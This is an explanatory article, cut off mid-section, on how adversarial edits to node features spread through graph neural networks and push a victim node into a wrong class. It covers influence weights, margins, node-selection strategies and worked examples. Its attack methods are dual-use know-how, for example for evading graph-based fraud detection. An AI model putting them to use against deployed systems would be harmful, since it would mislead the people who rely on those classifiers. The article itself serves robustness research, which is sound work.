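# How adversarial changes to node features spread through graph neural networks and move hidden representations toward a target

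## Message passing, perturbed features and target regions

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). Each node has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. To make a prediction for a node, the network combines that node's features with those of the nodes around it. This helps when linked nodes tend to be alike, but it can also let an attacker alter the prediction for one node by changing the features of another. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) gives the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and edits them so that a model misclassifies an account the fraudster doesn't control. How far such a change spreads, and whether it moves the other node's prediction to a class the attacker chose, depends on how the network passes information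 along edges.

### A citation graph and four networks

The usual test case is Cora, a collection of 2,708 scientific papers joined by 5,429 citation links. Kipf and Welling (2016) used it to test the graph convolutional network, or GCN, in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Each paper is a node. Its feature vector has 1,433 entries, one per word of a fixed vocabulary, and each entry is 1 if the paper contains that word and 0 if not. The papers fall into seven topics. Training uses the words and citations of every paper, but the topic labels of only 20 papers per topic, 140 in all. The trained network then predicts the topics of the rest, a task called node classification.

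Write $h_v^{(k)}$ for the vector that the network holds for node $v$ after layer $k$, its hidden representation, and start from the features: $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. With $N(v)$ for the neighbours of $v$, the general update rule, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, give it, is

$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\, a_v^{(k)}\big).$$

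At each layer, every node combines its neighbours' current vectors into one vector and merges that with its own. This process is called message passing, the term used in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), where each neighbour's message is a learned function of the two nodes' states and the receiving node adds the messages up. Every layer extends the reach by one edge. Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that a network with $L$ layers therefore takes in only the nodes within $L$ steps. GCNs tend to perform best with two layers, according to Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, so in a typical trained GCN an edit to a paper three citations away does not change the victim's prediction.

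Four networks recur in the literature on attacks, and they fill in the general rule differently. The GCN counts a node among its own neighbours and takes a weighted sum:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{(k)} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\Big).$$

Here $d_u$ is the number of neighbours of $u$ plus one, $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs one score per class, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

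GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, keeps a node's own vector apart from the summary of its neighbours:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(k)}\, \mathrm{CONCAT}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_k\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big).$$

CONCAT places the two vectors end to end, AGG can be a mean or an entry-by-entry maximum, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The method then rescales every vector to length 1, so two versions of the same node's representation are at most 2 apart. It also samples neighbours at random (25 and 10 for the two layers in the experiments), so an attacker node outside the sample has no effect on that pass.

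The graph attention network, or GAT, replaces the GCN's fixed coefficients with learned ones. In Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, the layer is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u^{(k-1)}\Big), \qquad \alpha_{vu} = \mathrm{softmax}_u\Big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}^{\top} \mathrm{CONCAT}(W h_v^{(k-1)}, W h_u^{(k-1)})\big)\Big),$$

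where $\mathbf{a}$ is a learned vector, LeakyReLU shrinks negative values instead of removing them, and the softmax makes the coefficients around $v$ add up to 1. Since the coefficients depend on the features, an edit to node $u$ alters its message and also the weight that the message receives.

The graph isomorphism network, or GIN, which Xu, Hu and colleagues designed to tell as many different neighbourhoods apart as message passing allows, uses a plain sum:

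$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1 + \epsilon^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that is either fixed or learned. The formula does not divide by the number of neighbours, so a change at one neighbour enters the sum at full size however many others there are.

### Perturbing features within a budget

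A feature perturbation replaces $x_u$ by $x_u + \delta_u$ at one or more nodes. Every attack has a budget, since without one the attacker could rewrite the data at will. An $\ell_0$ budget caps how many entries change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the typical form, with altered edges counted against the same total. An $\ell_2$ budget caps the ordinary length of $\delta_u$, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget caps its largest single entry. These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Adding one word to a Cora paper has size 1 under all three. Shifting all 1,433 entries by 0.01 has an $\ell_0$ size of 1,433, but an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.38 and an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.01.

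With continuous features, an attacker can compute the gradient of the victim's scores with respect to the features, take a small step along it, and repeat. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes this method, with a norm bound on the result. Small steps are impossible when the features record which words a paper contains, because each entry can only flip between 0 and 1. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may misjudge the effect of a flip. Zügner and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking a simplified GCN without the ReLU. The scores in that model are linear in the features, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a flip, and the attacker only has to pick the entry with the largest gradient that points in an allowed direction.

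A count of flips does not measure how odd an edited paper looks, so Zügner and colleagues let their attack, Nettack, add a word only if it often occurs in other papers alongside the words already present. They always allowed deletions. In papers on neural networks, Nettack altered words such as "david" without this test, but with it the most frequently altered words included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", which a reader would hardly notice.

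Many newer systems feed the network continuous vectors that a language model computes from a node's text, as in *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025). These vectors are harder to attack than continuous features that can be edited directly, because an attacker who can only edit text is limited to the vectors that some text produces. The choice of encoder also seems to affect robustness. In text attacks on a graph of medical papers, *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) found that simple word features separated the classes poorly and left the networks more vulnerable than the best language-model embeddings did. Some features are hard to change at all. *The Confidence Trap* notes that a bank fraudster can fake transactions more easily than a customer's age.

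*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) directly compares sparse and dense changes on models meant to work across many graphs. Changing about four entries per node cut accuracy by 52 percent relative to its clean level. With a sparse budget five times as large, the drop was 87 percent, the same as under the dense $\ell_\infty$ attack. Random sparse changes reduced accuracy by only 2 to 5 percent, so nearly all of the sparse attack's effect came from the choice of entries.

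### Direct and indirect, evasion and poisoning, targeted and untargeted

An attacker node is one whose features the attacker can change, and the victim node is the one whose prediction the attacker wants to change. In a direct attack, the victim is itself an attacker node. In an indirect attack, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, the changes reach the victim only through message passing. On Cora, their GCN classified 90 percent of the chosen victims correctly before any attack, 1 percent after a direct attack, and 67 percent after an indirect attack through five of the victim's neighbours. Their attack, Nettack, could alter edges as well as words, so these figures overstate what feature changes alone would achieve. They allowed each attack as many changes as the victim has neighbours, plus two, because predictions for well-connected nodes are harder to change. *Adversarial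 Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) later tested feature-only versions of five attacks on undefended networks and found average success rates of 94.85 percent on nodes with few neighbours and 11.92 percent on nodes with many.

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained model and leaves its weights unchanged, while a poisoning attack changes the data before training, so the weights change too. The two settings are similar on a graph like Cora, because training already uses the features of the papers whose topics the model must predict. Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning more realistic for that reason, and the Cora figures above come from networks that they retrained on the altered graph.

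The word "targeted" has two meanings in this literature. For node classification, Jin and colleagues call an attack targeted if it aims at a few chosen nodes and untargeted if it aims at all test nodes. Ngo and colleagues also use "targeted" for chosen nodes. For whole-graph classification, however, Jin and colleagues call an attack targeted if it aims for one specific label. The question of where a representation ends up requires this second meaning, in which a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class and an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong class. By this definition, Nettack is untargeted because its objective rewards whichever wrong class scores highest, though Jin and colleagues list it as targeted.

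### Drift and the target region

Let $\tilde h_v^{(k)}$ be the representation of $v$ after layer $k$ when the input contains the perturbation. The drift of $v$ at that layer is

$$\Delta_v^{(k)} = \tilde h_v^{(k)} - h_v^{(k)}.$$

At layer 0, the drift is the perturbation at the attacker nodes and zero everywhere else. In an evasion attack, this perturbation causes all the drift in later layers. After poisoning, the drift is harder to interpret because two training runs can arrange their hidden dimensions differently, so part of the measured difference may be unrelated to the attack.

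The target region for a class $t$ is the set of final representations to which the classifier gives a higher score for $t$ than for any other class:

$$R_t = \{h : s_t(h) > s_c(h) \text{ for every class } c \neq t\}.$$

In the GCN above, where the final vector consists of class scores, $R_t$ is the set of vectors whose $t$-th entry is the largest. The margin is the clean score of the true class minus the score of a competing class, and it measures how far the victim starts from $R_t$ in terms of scores. An untargeted attack succeeds once the victim leaves the region of its own class, while a targeted attack has to bring it into $R_t$, which further constrains the direction of the drift.

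In a network of two or three layers, a victim "converges to a target" only in the sense that its final representation lies in the target region. The computation stops after two or three steps and does not approach a limit. Literal convergence requires repetition. According to Kipf and Welling, the earliest graph neural networks repeatedly applied a contraction map, a function that brings any two inputs closer together, until the representations settled at a fixed point. Training is also repetitive, with up to 200 epochs, or passes over the data, in Kipf and Welling's experiments.

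"Trajectory" can refer to two different sequences. A layer path is the sequence of a node's hidden representations from the first layer to the last in one forward pass. In a two-layer GCN on Cora, it starts with a vector of 1,433 entries and ends with one of seven. Because these vectors lie in different spaces, only representations from the same layer can be subtracted from each other. A training trajectory is the sequence of a node's representations at one fixed layer across epochs. An evasion attack changes the layer path but not the training trajectory, because training is over. Pictures of attacks often show neither sequence. For instance, *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) plots a victim before and after the attacker adds a fake node to the graph, with a dashed line from the victim's own cluster into that of a wrong class.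 The line joins a clean and a perturbed representation, so it shows drift in two dimensions.

### Four nodes and four accounts

A graph small enough to compute by hand has four nodes, $a$, $v$, $b$ and $c$, and the edges $a$–$v$, $v$–$b$, $v$–$c$ and $b$–$c$. Node $v$ is the victim. It has three neighbours, two of which are also linked to each other, while $a$ hangs on $v$ alone. Take the averaging variant of the GCN that Hamilton and colleagues derived, in which each node takes the plain mean of itself and its neighbours. Let the weight matrices leave vectors unchanged and let all features be zero or positive, so that the ReLU has no effect. If the attacker raises one feature of $a$ by 1, the drift in that feature is:

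| Layer | $a$ | $v$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Nodes $b$ and $c$ lie two steps from $a$, so a change at $a$ does not reach them until the second layer. Suppose there are two words and two classes, and the final value for each word is the score of the matching class. Nodes $a$ and $v$ contain the first word, and $b$ and $c$ contain the second. After two layers, $v$ scores 0.54 for the first class and 0.46 for the second. Adding the second word to $a$ raises the second score by 3/16, to 0.65, which exceeds 0.54, so a single flip at another node moves $v$ into the target region. If $b$ had contained the first word instead of the second, the clean scores would have been 0.77 and 0.23, and even replacing the first word with the second at $a$ would have left $v$ in its own class, at 0.58 to 0.42.

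Real networks have learned weights, other aggregation rules and thousands of nodes. Researchers have explained drift in them in four ways, which overlap more than they conflict. The first explanation is based on influence weights, the share of a victim node's final representation that comes from a given node's input, so drift depends on the attacker's position in the graph. In the second, drift depends on the weight matrices, which can stretch or shrink a difference at every layer. In the third, it depends on the aggregation rule, since one extreme neighbour can move a sum or a mean a long way but barely moves a median. The fourth tracks the hidden states from layer to layer and treats an attack as something that redirects the whole sequence.

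## The view that influence weights decide who is affected

In the four-node graph, an edit to $a$ moved $v$ by an amount that depended only on the edges, because the weight matrices left every vector unchanged. A trained network's matrices do change vectors, but the network applies the same matrices at every node. If they act on every node's contribution alike, the graph alone determines which nodes' features matter to which predictions, and an attacker who has never seen the trained network could still work out which nodes to edit. This condition holds exactly in a linear network. With ReLUs, it holds on average, under an assumption about how they switch on.

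### Drift in a linear network

Take the averaging GCN without its ReLU. With $d_j$ again the number of neighbours plus one, let $M$ be the matrix with $M_{ji} = 1/d_j$ if $i$ is $j$ itself or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise. One layer is then

$$h_j^{(k)} = W^{(k)} \sum_i M_{ji}\, h_i^{(k-1)}.$$

Subtracting the clean computation from the perturbed one gives the same equation with drifts in place of representations. If the attacker adds $\delta_i$ to the features of each node $i$, the drift after $L$ layers is

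$$\Delta_j^{(L)} = W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} \sum_i [M^L]_{ji}\, \delta_i .$$

The number $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the influence weight of $i$ on $j$. Each row of $M$ adds up to 1, so $M$ also describes a random walk: a walker at $j$ stays put or moves to a neighbour, each option with probability $1/d_j$. The influence weight is the chance that a walker who starts at $j$ is at $i$ after $L$ steps. To compute it by hand, list the $L$-step walks from $j$ to $i$, multiply the probabilities along each walk, and add the products. With two layers and $v$ as the victim, this gives:

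| Edited node | Two-step walks from $v$ | Influence weight on $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | via $v$: 1/16; via $a$: 1/8 | 0.1875 |
| $b$ | via $v$: 1/16; via $b$: 1/12; via $c$: 1/12 | 0.2292 |
| $c$ | via $v$: 1/16; via $b$: 1/12; via $c$: 1/12 | 0.2292 |
| $v$ | via $v$: 1/16; via $a$: 1/8; via $b$: 1/12; via $c$: 1/12 | 0.3542 |

Both $a$ and $b$ are neighbours of $v$, but $b$ has more influence because of the extra walk through $c$. Without that walk, $b$'s weight would be 0.1458, and $a$ would be the better node to edit.

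A node with many neighbours has more influence on a node with few than that node has on it, because the matrix satisfies $d_j [M^L]_{ji} = d_i [M^L]_{ij}$. In the example, $v$ has a weight of 0.375 on $a$, twice the weight of $a$ on $v$.

### What the ReLUs change

Xu and colleagues extended this result to networks with ReLUs in their 2018 paper on jumping knowledge networks. At any given input, each ReLU acts as a switch, on for a positive value and off for a negative one. Let $D_u^{(k)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on at node $u$ in layer $k$ and a 0 for each that is off. By the chain rule, the derivative of $j$'s output with respect to $i$'s features is a sum over walks $p$, which start at $p_L = j$ and end at $p_0 = i$:

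$$\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p} \prod_{k=L}^{1} \frac{1}{d_{p_k}}\, D_{p_k}^{(k)}\, W^{(k)} .$$

Multiplying out the matrices splits each walk into many paths through individual units of the network. A path contributes the product of the weights along it if all its ReLUs are on, and nothing otherwise. Xu and colleagues then assume that every path is on with the same probability $\rho$, which follows if the ReLUs switch on independently and with equal probability. Taking the average gives

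$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i}\right] = \rho\, [M^L]_{ji}\, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} .$$

Only the middle factor depends on which two nodes are involved. The ReLUs shrink all expected effects by the same factor $\rho$, so the ranking of attacker nodes is the same as in the linear network.

Xu and colleagues measure influence by summing the absolute values of the derivative's entries and conclude that each node's expected share follows the random walk. This conclusion is less exact than the formula because the average of an absolute value can be larger than the absolute value of the average. The threshold derived below avoids this problem by using the derivative itself.

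The standard GCN divides by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ instead of $d_j$. This multiplies each influence weight by $\sqrt{d_j/d_i}$, which gives attacker nodes with few neighbours relatively more weight. Xu and colleagues consider the difference small, especially if the two nodes have similar numbers of neighbours. In the four-node graph, the difference is just large enough to reverse the order of $a$ and $b$, whose weights become 0.2652 and 0.2646.

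### When the prediction changes

An influence weight gives the size of the drift relative to the edit. Whether the prediction changes also depends on the victim's margin and the direction of the edit. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) combines the influence weight, margin and direction in one condition.

They let the attacker add the same vector $\epsilon$ to the features of every node in a set $S$, and they replace the network's scores by their averages over the random ReLUs. Let $w_c$ be the row for class $c$ in the matrix $\rho\, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}$. The attack then changes $j$'s score for class $c$ by $w_c^{\top}\epsilon$ times the summed influence weights of $S$ on $j$. If $y$ is the true class, $k$ the competing class and $m_j$ the margin between them, the score of $k$ overtakes that of $y$ when

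$$m_j - (w_k - w_y)^{\top}\epsilon \sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji} < 0 .$$

For a positive $(w_k - w_y)^{\top}\epsilon$, rearranging gives

$$\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji} > \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = \frac{m_j}{(w_k - w_y)^{\top}\epsilon} .$$

The denominator is how much the perturbation would reduce the margin over the competing class at an influence weight of 1. If it is zero or negative, no amount of influence moves $j$ into class $k$. With more than two classes, the strongest competitor can change as $S$ grows, so $\theta_j$ is a fixed number only in the two-class case.

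Suppose there are two classes, $v$ has a margin of 0.6, and the perturbation has a push of 2. The network then misclassifies $v$ if the total influence weight of the edited nodes exceeds 0.6/2 = 0.3. Editing $a$ alone gives a weight of 0.1875 and leaves a margin of 0.225, while editing $b$ alone leaves a margin of 0.142. Editing both gives a weight of 0.4167 and lowers the margin to −0.233, so the network misclassifies $v$. Editing only $v$ itself is also enough, since its weight is 0.3542. Editing $a$ alone would succeed only if the push exceeded 3.2.

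The same rule explains both word edits described earlier for this graph. When $a$ gained the second word, the margin was 0.083 and the push was 1, so the threshold was well below $a$'s weight. When $b$ contained the first word, the margin was 0.54 and replacing the word at $a$ had a push of 2, so the threshold was 0.27, which is above $a$'s weight.

### Choosing which nodes to edit

An attacker who wants as many errors as possible has to consider all victims when choosing $S$. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) shows that, under the ReLU assumption and a further assumption about the labels, the expected first-order change in the total loss from editing node $i$ is proportional to $\sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$, the sum of column $i$ of $M^L$. The paper's first and simplest strategy, RWCS (random walk column sum), edits the permitted nodes with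 the largest sums. In the four-node graph, the sums are 1.34 for $v$, 0.97 for $b$ and $c$, and 0.73 for $a$.

In a test on Citeseer, a citation graph of 3,327 papers, RWCS raised the loss almost linearly as the edits grew, as the formula predicts, but the number of errors soon levelled off. Once a victim is in the wrong class, pushing it further increases the loss without adding an error, and nodes with large column sums often push the same victims. Ma, Ding and Mei therefore modified RWCS to create GC-RWCS. After choosing each node, GC-RWCS excludes that node's neighbours as candidates and stops counting the victims that node already influences strongly.

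Ma, Deng and Mei replaced these corrections with influence maximisation, a known problem from the study of social networks in which a few people are chosen to be persuaded first so that an idea spreads to as many others as possible. In the linear threshold model of such spreading, a person adopts the idea once the combined weight of their persuaded contacts reaches a personal threshold. An attack on a graph neural network has the same form, with attacker nodes corresponding to the people persuaded first and misclassified victim nodes to the people who then adopt the idea. The attack is simpler in one respect, because a misclassified node does not go on to cause others to be misclassified, as the influence weights already include every walk.

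Finding the best set is still NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently. The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether a few of the given sets together contain every element of a larger one. Each candidate attacker represents a set and each victim an element, with thresholds so low that any influence from one attacker is enough to affect a victim. Choosing a few attackers that together reach every victim then solves set cover.

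A greedy method, which adds whichever node helps most at each step, works well if the objective is submodular: a node adds no more to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it. With fixed thresholds this fails. In the example, adding $b$ to an empty set produces no error at $v$, while adding it to $a$ produces one. Ma, Deng and Mei avoid the difficulty by treating thresholds as random, which an attacker without access to the model has to do anyway. The expected number of errors is then

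$$\sum_j F_j\Big(\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji}\Big),$$

where $F_j(x)$ is the probability that $j$'s threshold lies below $x$. If small positive thresholds are more likely than large ones, or equally likely up to some limit, each further unit of influence is at most as likely to tip a victim as the one before, and the sum is submodular. Suppose that $v$'s threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4. Editing $b$ alone then succeeds with a probability of 57 percent. Adding $b$ to $a$ raises the probability from 47 to 100 percent, a gain of 53 points. For objectives of this kind, a greedy choice always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible value.

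This guarantee applies to expected errors under the assumed thresholds. To check the assumption, Ma, Deng and Mei trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora from different starting weights and computed the thresholds of randomly chosen nodes. In most cases, larger positive thresholds were rarer, as assumed.

The two resulting strategies differ only in the distribution they assume, which is normal for InfMax-Norm and uniform for InfMax-Unif. Because of the uniform distribution, InfMax-Unif adds up each victim's total influence from $S$, up to a cap. Without the cap, InfMax-Unif is the same as RWCS.

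### How well the strategies work

Ma, Deng and Mei edited 1 percent of the nodes, about 27 papers on Cora, and averaged the results over 40 trials. They excluded the best-connected tenth of the nodes because a real attacker would struggle to take over such nodes, such as a celebrity's account on a social network. All strategies added the same vector to the features of the chosen nodes. The vector changed 2 percent of the entries, which they chose using 20 separately trained GCNs, so the attack used no information from the network under attack. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two-layer networks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed (19,717 papers) after the attack.

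| Choice of nodes | GCN, Cora | GAT, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5 | 87.7 | 75.0 | 85.7 |
| Random | 77.6 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 79.1 |
| Most neighbours | 73.4 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 73.2 |
| RWCS | 75.7 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 78.1 |
| GC-RWCS | 70.0 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 70.4 |
| InfMax-Unif | 68.8 | 55.9 | 60.7 | 69.5 |
| InfMax-Norm | 69.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 67.5 |

On Cora, InfMax-Unif lowered the GCN's accuracy by 16.7 points. Attacking random nodes lowered it by 7.9, so the choice of nodes accounts for a little over half of the damage. Most of that benefit comes from avoiding overlap between the chosen nodes' influence. GC-RWCS does almost as well as the InfMax strategies, while RWCS, which uses influence weights without any correction, does worse than picking the nodes with the most neighbours.

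These edits moved each altered entry by 10, although an ordinary entry on Cora is 0 or 1, so no change of words could produce them. With the milder edits of the 2020 study, which moved each entry by 1, InfMax-Unif reduced the GCN's accuracy to 77.9 percent, compared with 81.7 percent when nodes were chosen at random. The number of edited nodes may also be unrealistic. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) accepted the novelty of the approach but called control over 1 percent of a graph's nodes "not very realistic".

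The experiments also test the theory only loosely. Ma, Deng and Mei computed influence from four-step walks, although the GCN had only two layers. They set the cap in InfMax-Unif to 0.01, so a very small influence weight was enough for a victim to count as fully covered. The results are good evidence that spreading attacker nodes across different parts of the graph helps the attack, but they do not show whether individual victims change class at the thresholds the formula gives.

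### Tailoring the edit to the node

If each attacker node $i$ can have a different edit, with push $q_i$ toward the competing class, the condition becomes $\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji}\, q_i > m_j$. A node with little influence can then compensate with an edit that has a larger push, so it makes sense to choose nodes and edits together.

*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with a linear stand-in for the network under attack. For each candidate node and each victim near it, the method finds the edit that most favours a wrong class. This is easy in a linear model, because the best value of every feature is its upper or lower limit, and the attacker keeps only the few changes with the largest effect. On Cora, each change is a flip between 0 and 1. The method then scores the candidate by the number of victims it can send to the same wrong class, and builds a single edit from the changes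 that recur most often across those victims. It requires a common class because edits toward different classes can cancel out when combined.

GAIM cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.3 to 67.6 percent by changing 2 percent of the features on 1 percent of the nodes. Applying one shared edit to random nodes lowered it only to 82.6 percent. In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced GAIM's individual edits with one shared edit for all attacker nodes. Accuracy fell only to 77.7 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for the full method in that test. On these figures, the content of the edit did more damage than the choice of nodes.

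Yang and colleagues also reran InfMax-Unif, which left the GCN with 83.5 percent accuracy, slightly higher than when random nodes were attacked. RWCS was more effective, reducing accuracy to 80.7 percent. The threshold formula suggests that weak edits may explain the difference. Weaker edits raise the thresholds, and a strategy with a cap of 0.01 then spreads its influence too thinly to push any node past its threshold. Ma, Deng and Mei had already found that RWCS sometimes beat InfMax-Unif on GCNs in their own tests with very small edits. Yang and colleagues do not report the size of their edits, so it is unclear whether they were weaker.

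*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) completely solves the linear problem for a single victim. When the attacker has one $\ell_2$ budget to share among several nodes, the best attack edits all of them in the direction that most raises the competing class's score relative to the true class's, with each edit's length proportional to the node's influence weight. In the four-node graph, splitting the budget this way between $a$ and $b$ moves $v$'s scores 29 percent further than using it all on $b$. For word features, the attacker multiplies each node's influence weight by the effect of each possible flip and makes the flips with the largest products.

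Mafi and colleagues tested this attack, SepAttack, on ordinary two-layer GCNs with their ReLUs in place, using 40 correctly classified papers per graph. Five flips at the neighbours of a Cora paper changed its predicted class in 19.0 percent of cases, and five flips at the paper itself did so in 23.0 percent. Nettack's figures were 16.5 and 19.5 percent. Influence weights therefore help find better edits, but with five flips, a realistic number, about four in five papers still kept their predicted class.

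The indirect attack in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) applies the same two steps to sensor networks, first selecting influential nodes and then perturbing their features.

### Do ReLUs switch on independently?

In a real network, the input determines which ReLUs are on. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) called this assumption unrealistic for ordinary neural networks because it makes the activation of a path independent of the data. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020) relies on a similar assumption and calls it the "weakest link" of the analysis. The objection is especially relevant to attacks, since an attacker's changes to the input may switch some ReLUs on or off.

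A network with one feature and two hidden units shows how wrong the average can be. The first unit multiplies the feature by 1, the second multiplies it by −1, and the output adds the two units after their ReLUs. The output is therefore the absolute value of the feature, so raising the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Without the ReLUs, the two contributions would cancel and the output would never change. At any nonzero input, exactly one unit is on and the derivative is 1 or −1, but the formula puts the average derivative at 0. Mafi and colleagues treat the greatest drift in the linear network as an upper limit for the real one, but the drift in this example exceeds that limit.

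The ReLUs can also change the ranking of attacker nodes. Two thirds of $a$'s influence on $v$ comes from the walk that stays at $a$ during the first layer. If the units that carry the edited feature are off at $a$ and on everywhere else, that walk contributes nothing and $a$'s weight falls from 0.1875 to 0.0625. *GNNBleed* (2023), a study of how attackers can infer private edges from a network's outputs, gives this kind of saturation as one reason the derivatives differ systematically from node to node.

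Most of the evidence from trained networks is more favourable. Xu and colleagues drew heat maps of influence in trained GCNs that look like maps of the matching random walks, but they report no measure of the error. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) tests a related prediction. If a network behaves linearly, the gradient with respect to an edge in one layer should equal the effect of removing that edge from that layer. The two measures largely agreed in trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers. As an edge's weight fell from 1 to 0, few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. These tests changed edges, so they are only indirect evidence about feature attacks. The near-linear rise in loss under RWCS is more direct evidence, but that loss is summed over all nodes, so errors at single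 nodes can cancel out.

The assumption seems good enough for choosing attacker nodes across a whole graph, but less reliable for predicting what happens to a single victim. An attacker who knows the trained network doesn't need the assumption. As long as an edit doesn't turn any ReLU on or off, the network is exactly linear around the clean input, and summing over walks with the actual ReLU states gives the exact drift.

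### What attention does to the formula

The derivation also requires aggregation weights that do not depend on the features. *Influence-Based Mini-Batching for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) states this condition in its own version of the proof, which it uses to decide which nodes to load together. A GAT violates it. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the random walk with a biased one that follows the attention coefficients, but this covers only part of the drift. Write $\alpha_{ji}$ for the clean coefficients and $\tilde\alpha_{ji}$ for the perturbed ones. Before the nonlinearity, the drift in one attention layer is

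$$\sum_i \tilde\alpha_{ji}\, W \Delta_i \;+\; \sum_i (\tilde\alpha_{ji} - \alpha_{ji})\, W h_i .$$

The first sum is the drift of the messages, as in a GCN, but weighted by the perturbed coefficients. The second sum has no counterpart in a GCN. It arises because an edit at one node changes how much attention every node around $j$ receives, including nodes the attacker never edited. Since the coefficients add up to 1, the second sum is zero if all the clean messages are identical, and it can be large if they differ.

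Suppose that in a single attention layer, $v$ gives equal attention, 0.25, to itself and each of its three neighbours, and that each message alone would give a margin of 0.6. An edit to $a$ with a push of 2 lowers the margin to 0.1, so $v$ keeps its class. If the edit also raises $a$'s attention score by 2.2 before the softmax, $a$'s share grows from 0.25 to 0.75 and the margin drops to −0.9. An edit can also lower the attention $v$ gives to the edited node, which weakens the edit's effect. The graph alone doesn't show which will happen.

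Influence weights computed without attention remain useful against GATs. InfMax-Unif was the most effective strategy on Cora in the original experiments. It also beat GAIM there in the rerun by Yang and colleagues, reducing accuracy to 52.7 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for GAIM. Mafi and colleagues computed a perturbation of all nodes from a GCN's weights and found that, on two graphs with continuous features, it damaged GATs and other networks almost exactly as much as it damaged the GCN. However, ordinary gradient attacks transferred about equally well, and on word features SepAttack kept only 21 to 69 percent of its effect.

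The size of the damage is a separate question from which nodes are affected. Yang and colleagues also tested a graph of 232,965 Reddit posts with about 100 neighbours per post on average, so averaging gives a single edited post an influence weight of around 1 percent in one layer. When they edited one post in a thousand, chosen at random, the GCN's accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 93.8 percent. The GAT's fell from 93.4 to 44.5 percent, with large differences between runs. This would happen if the GAT shifted its attention to the edited posts, but Yang and colleagues did not report the attention coefficients.

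## The view that weight matrices decide how much a perturbation grows

Influence weights rank the nodes an attacker could edit, but the size of the drift also depends on the weight matrices. In the linear network, the product of these matrices multiplies every influence weight, so how far the same edit at the same node moves a victim depends on the trained matrices. If the edit switches ReLUs on or off, the drift can exceed what that product predicts. Researchers who focus on the weight matrices therefore look for an upper bound on the drift that holds whichever ReLUs are on.

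### The worst case for the whole graph

The limit uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest factor by which the function can enlarge a difference between two inputs. For multiplication by a matrix $W$, this constant is the spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. For a ReLU it is 1, because two positive inputs stay equally far apart and no other pair moves further apart. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that the constants of successive layers multiply, because each layer can enlarge the difference it receives from the previous one.

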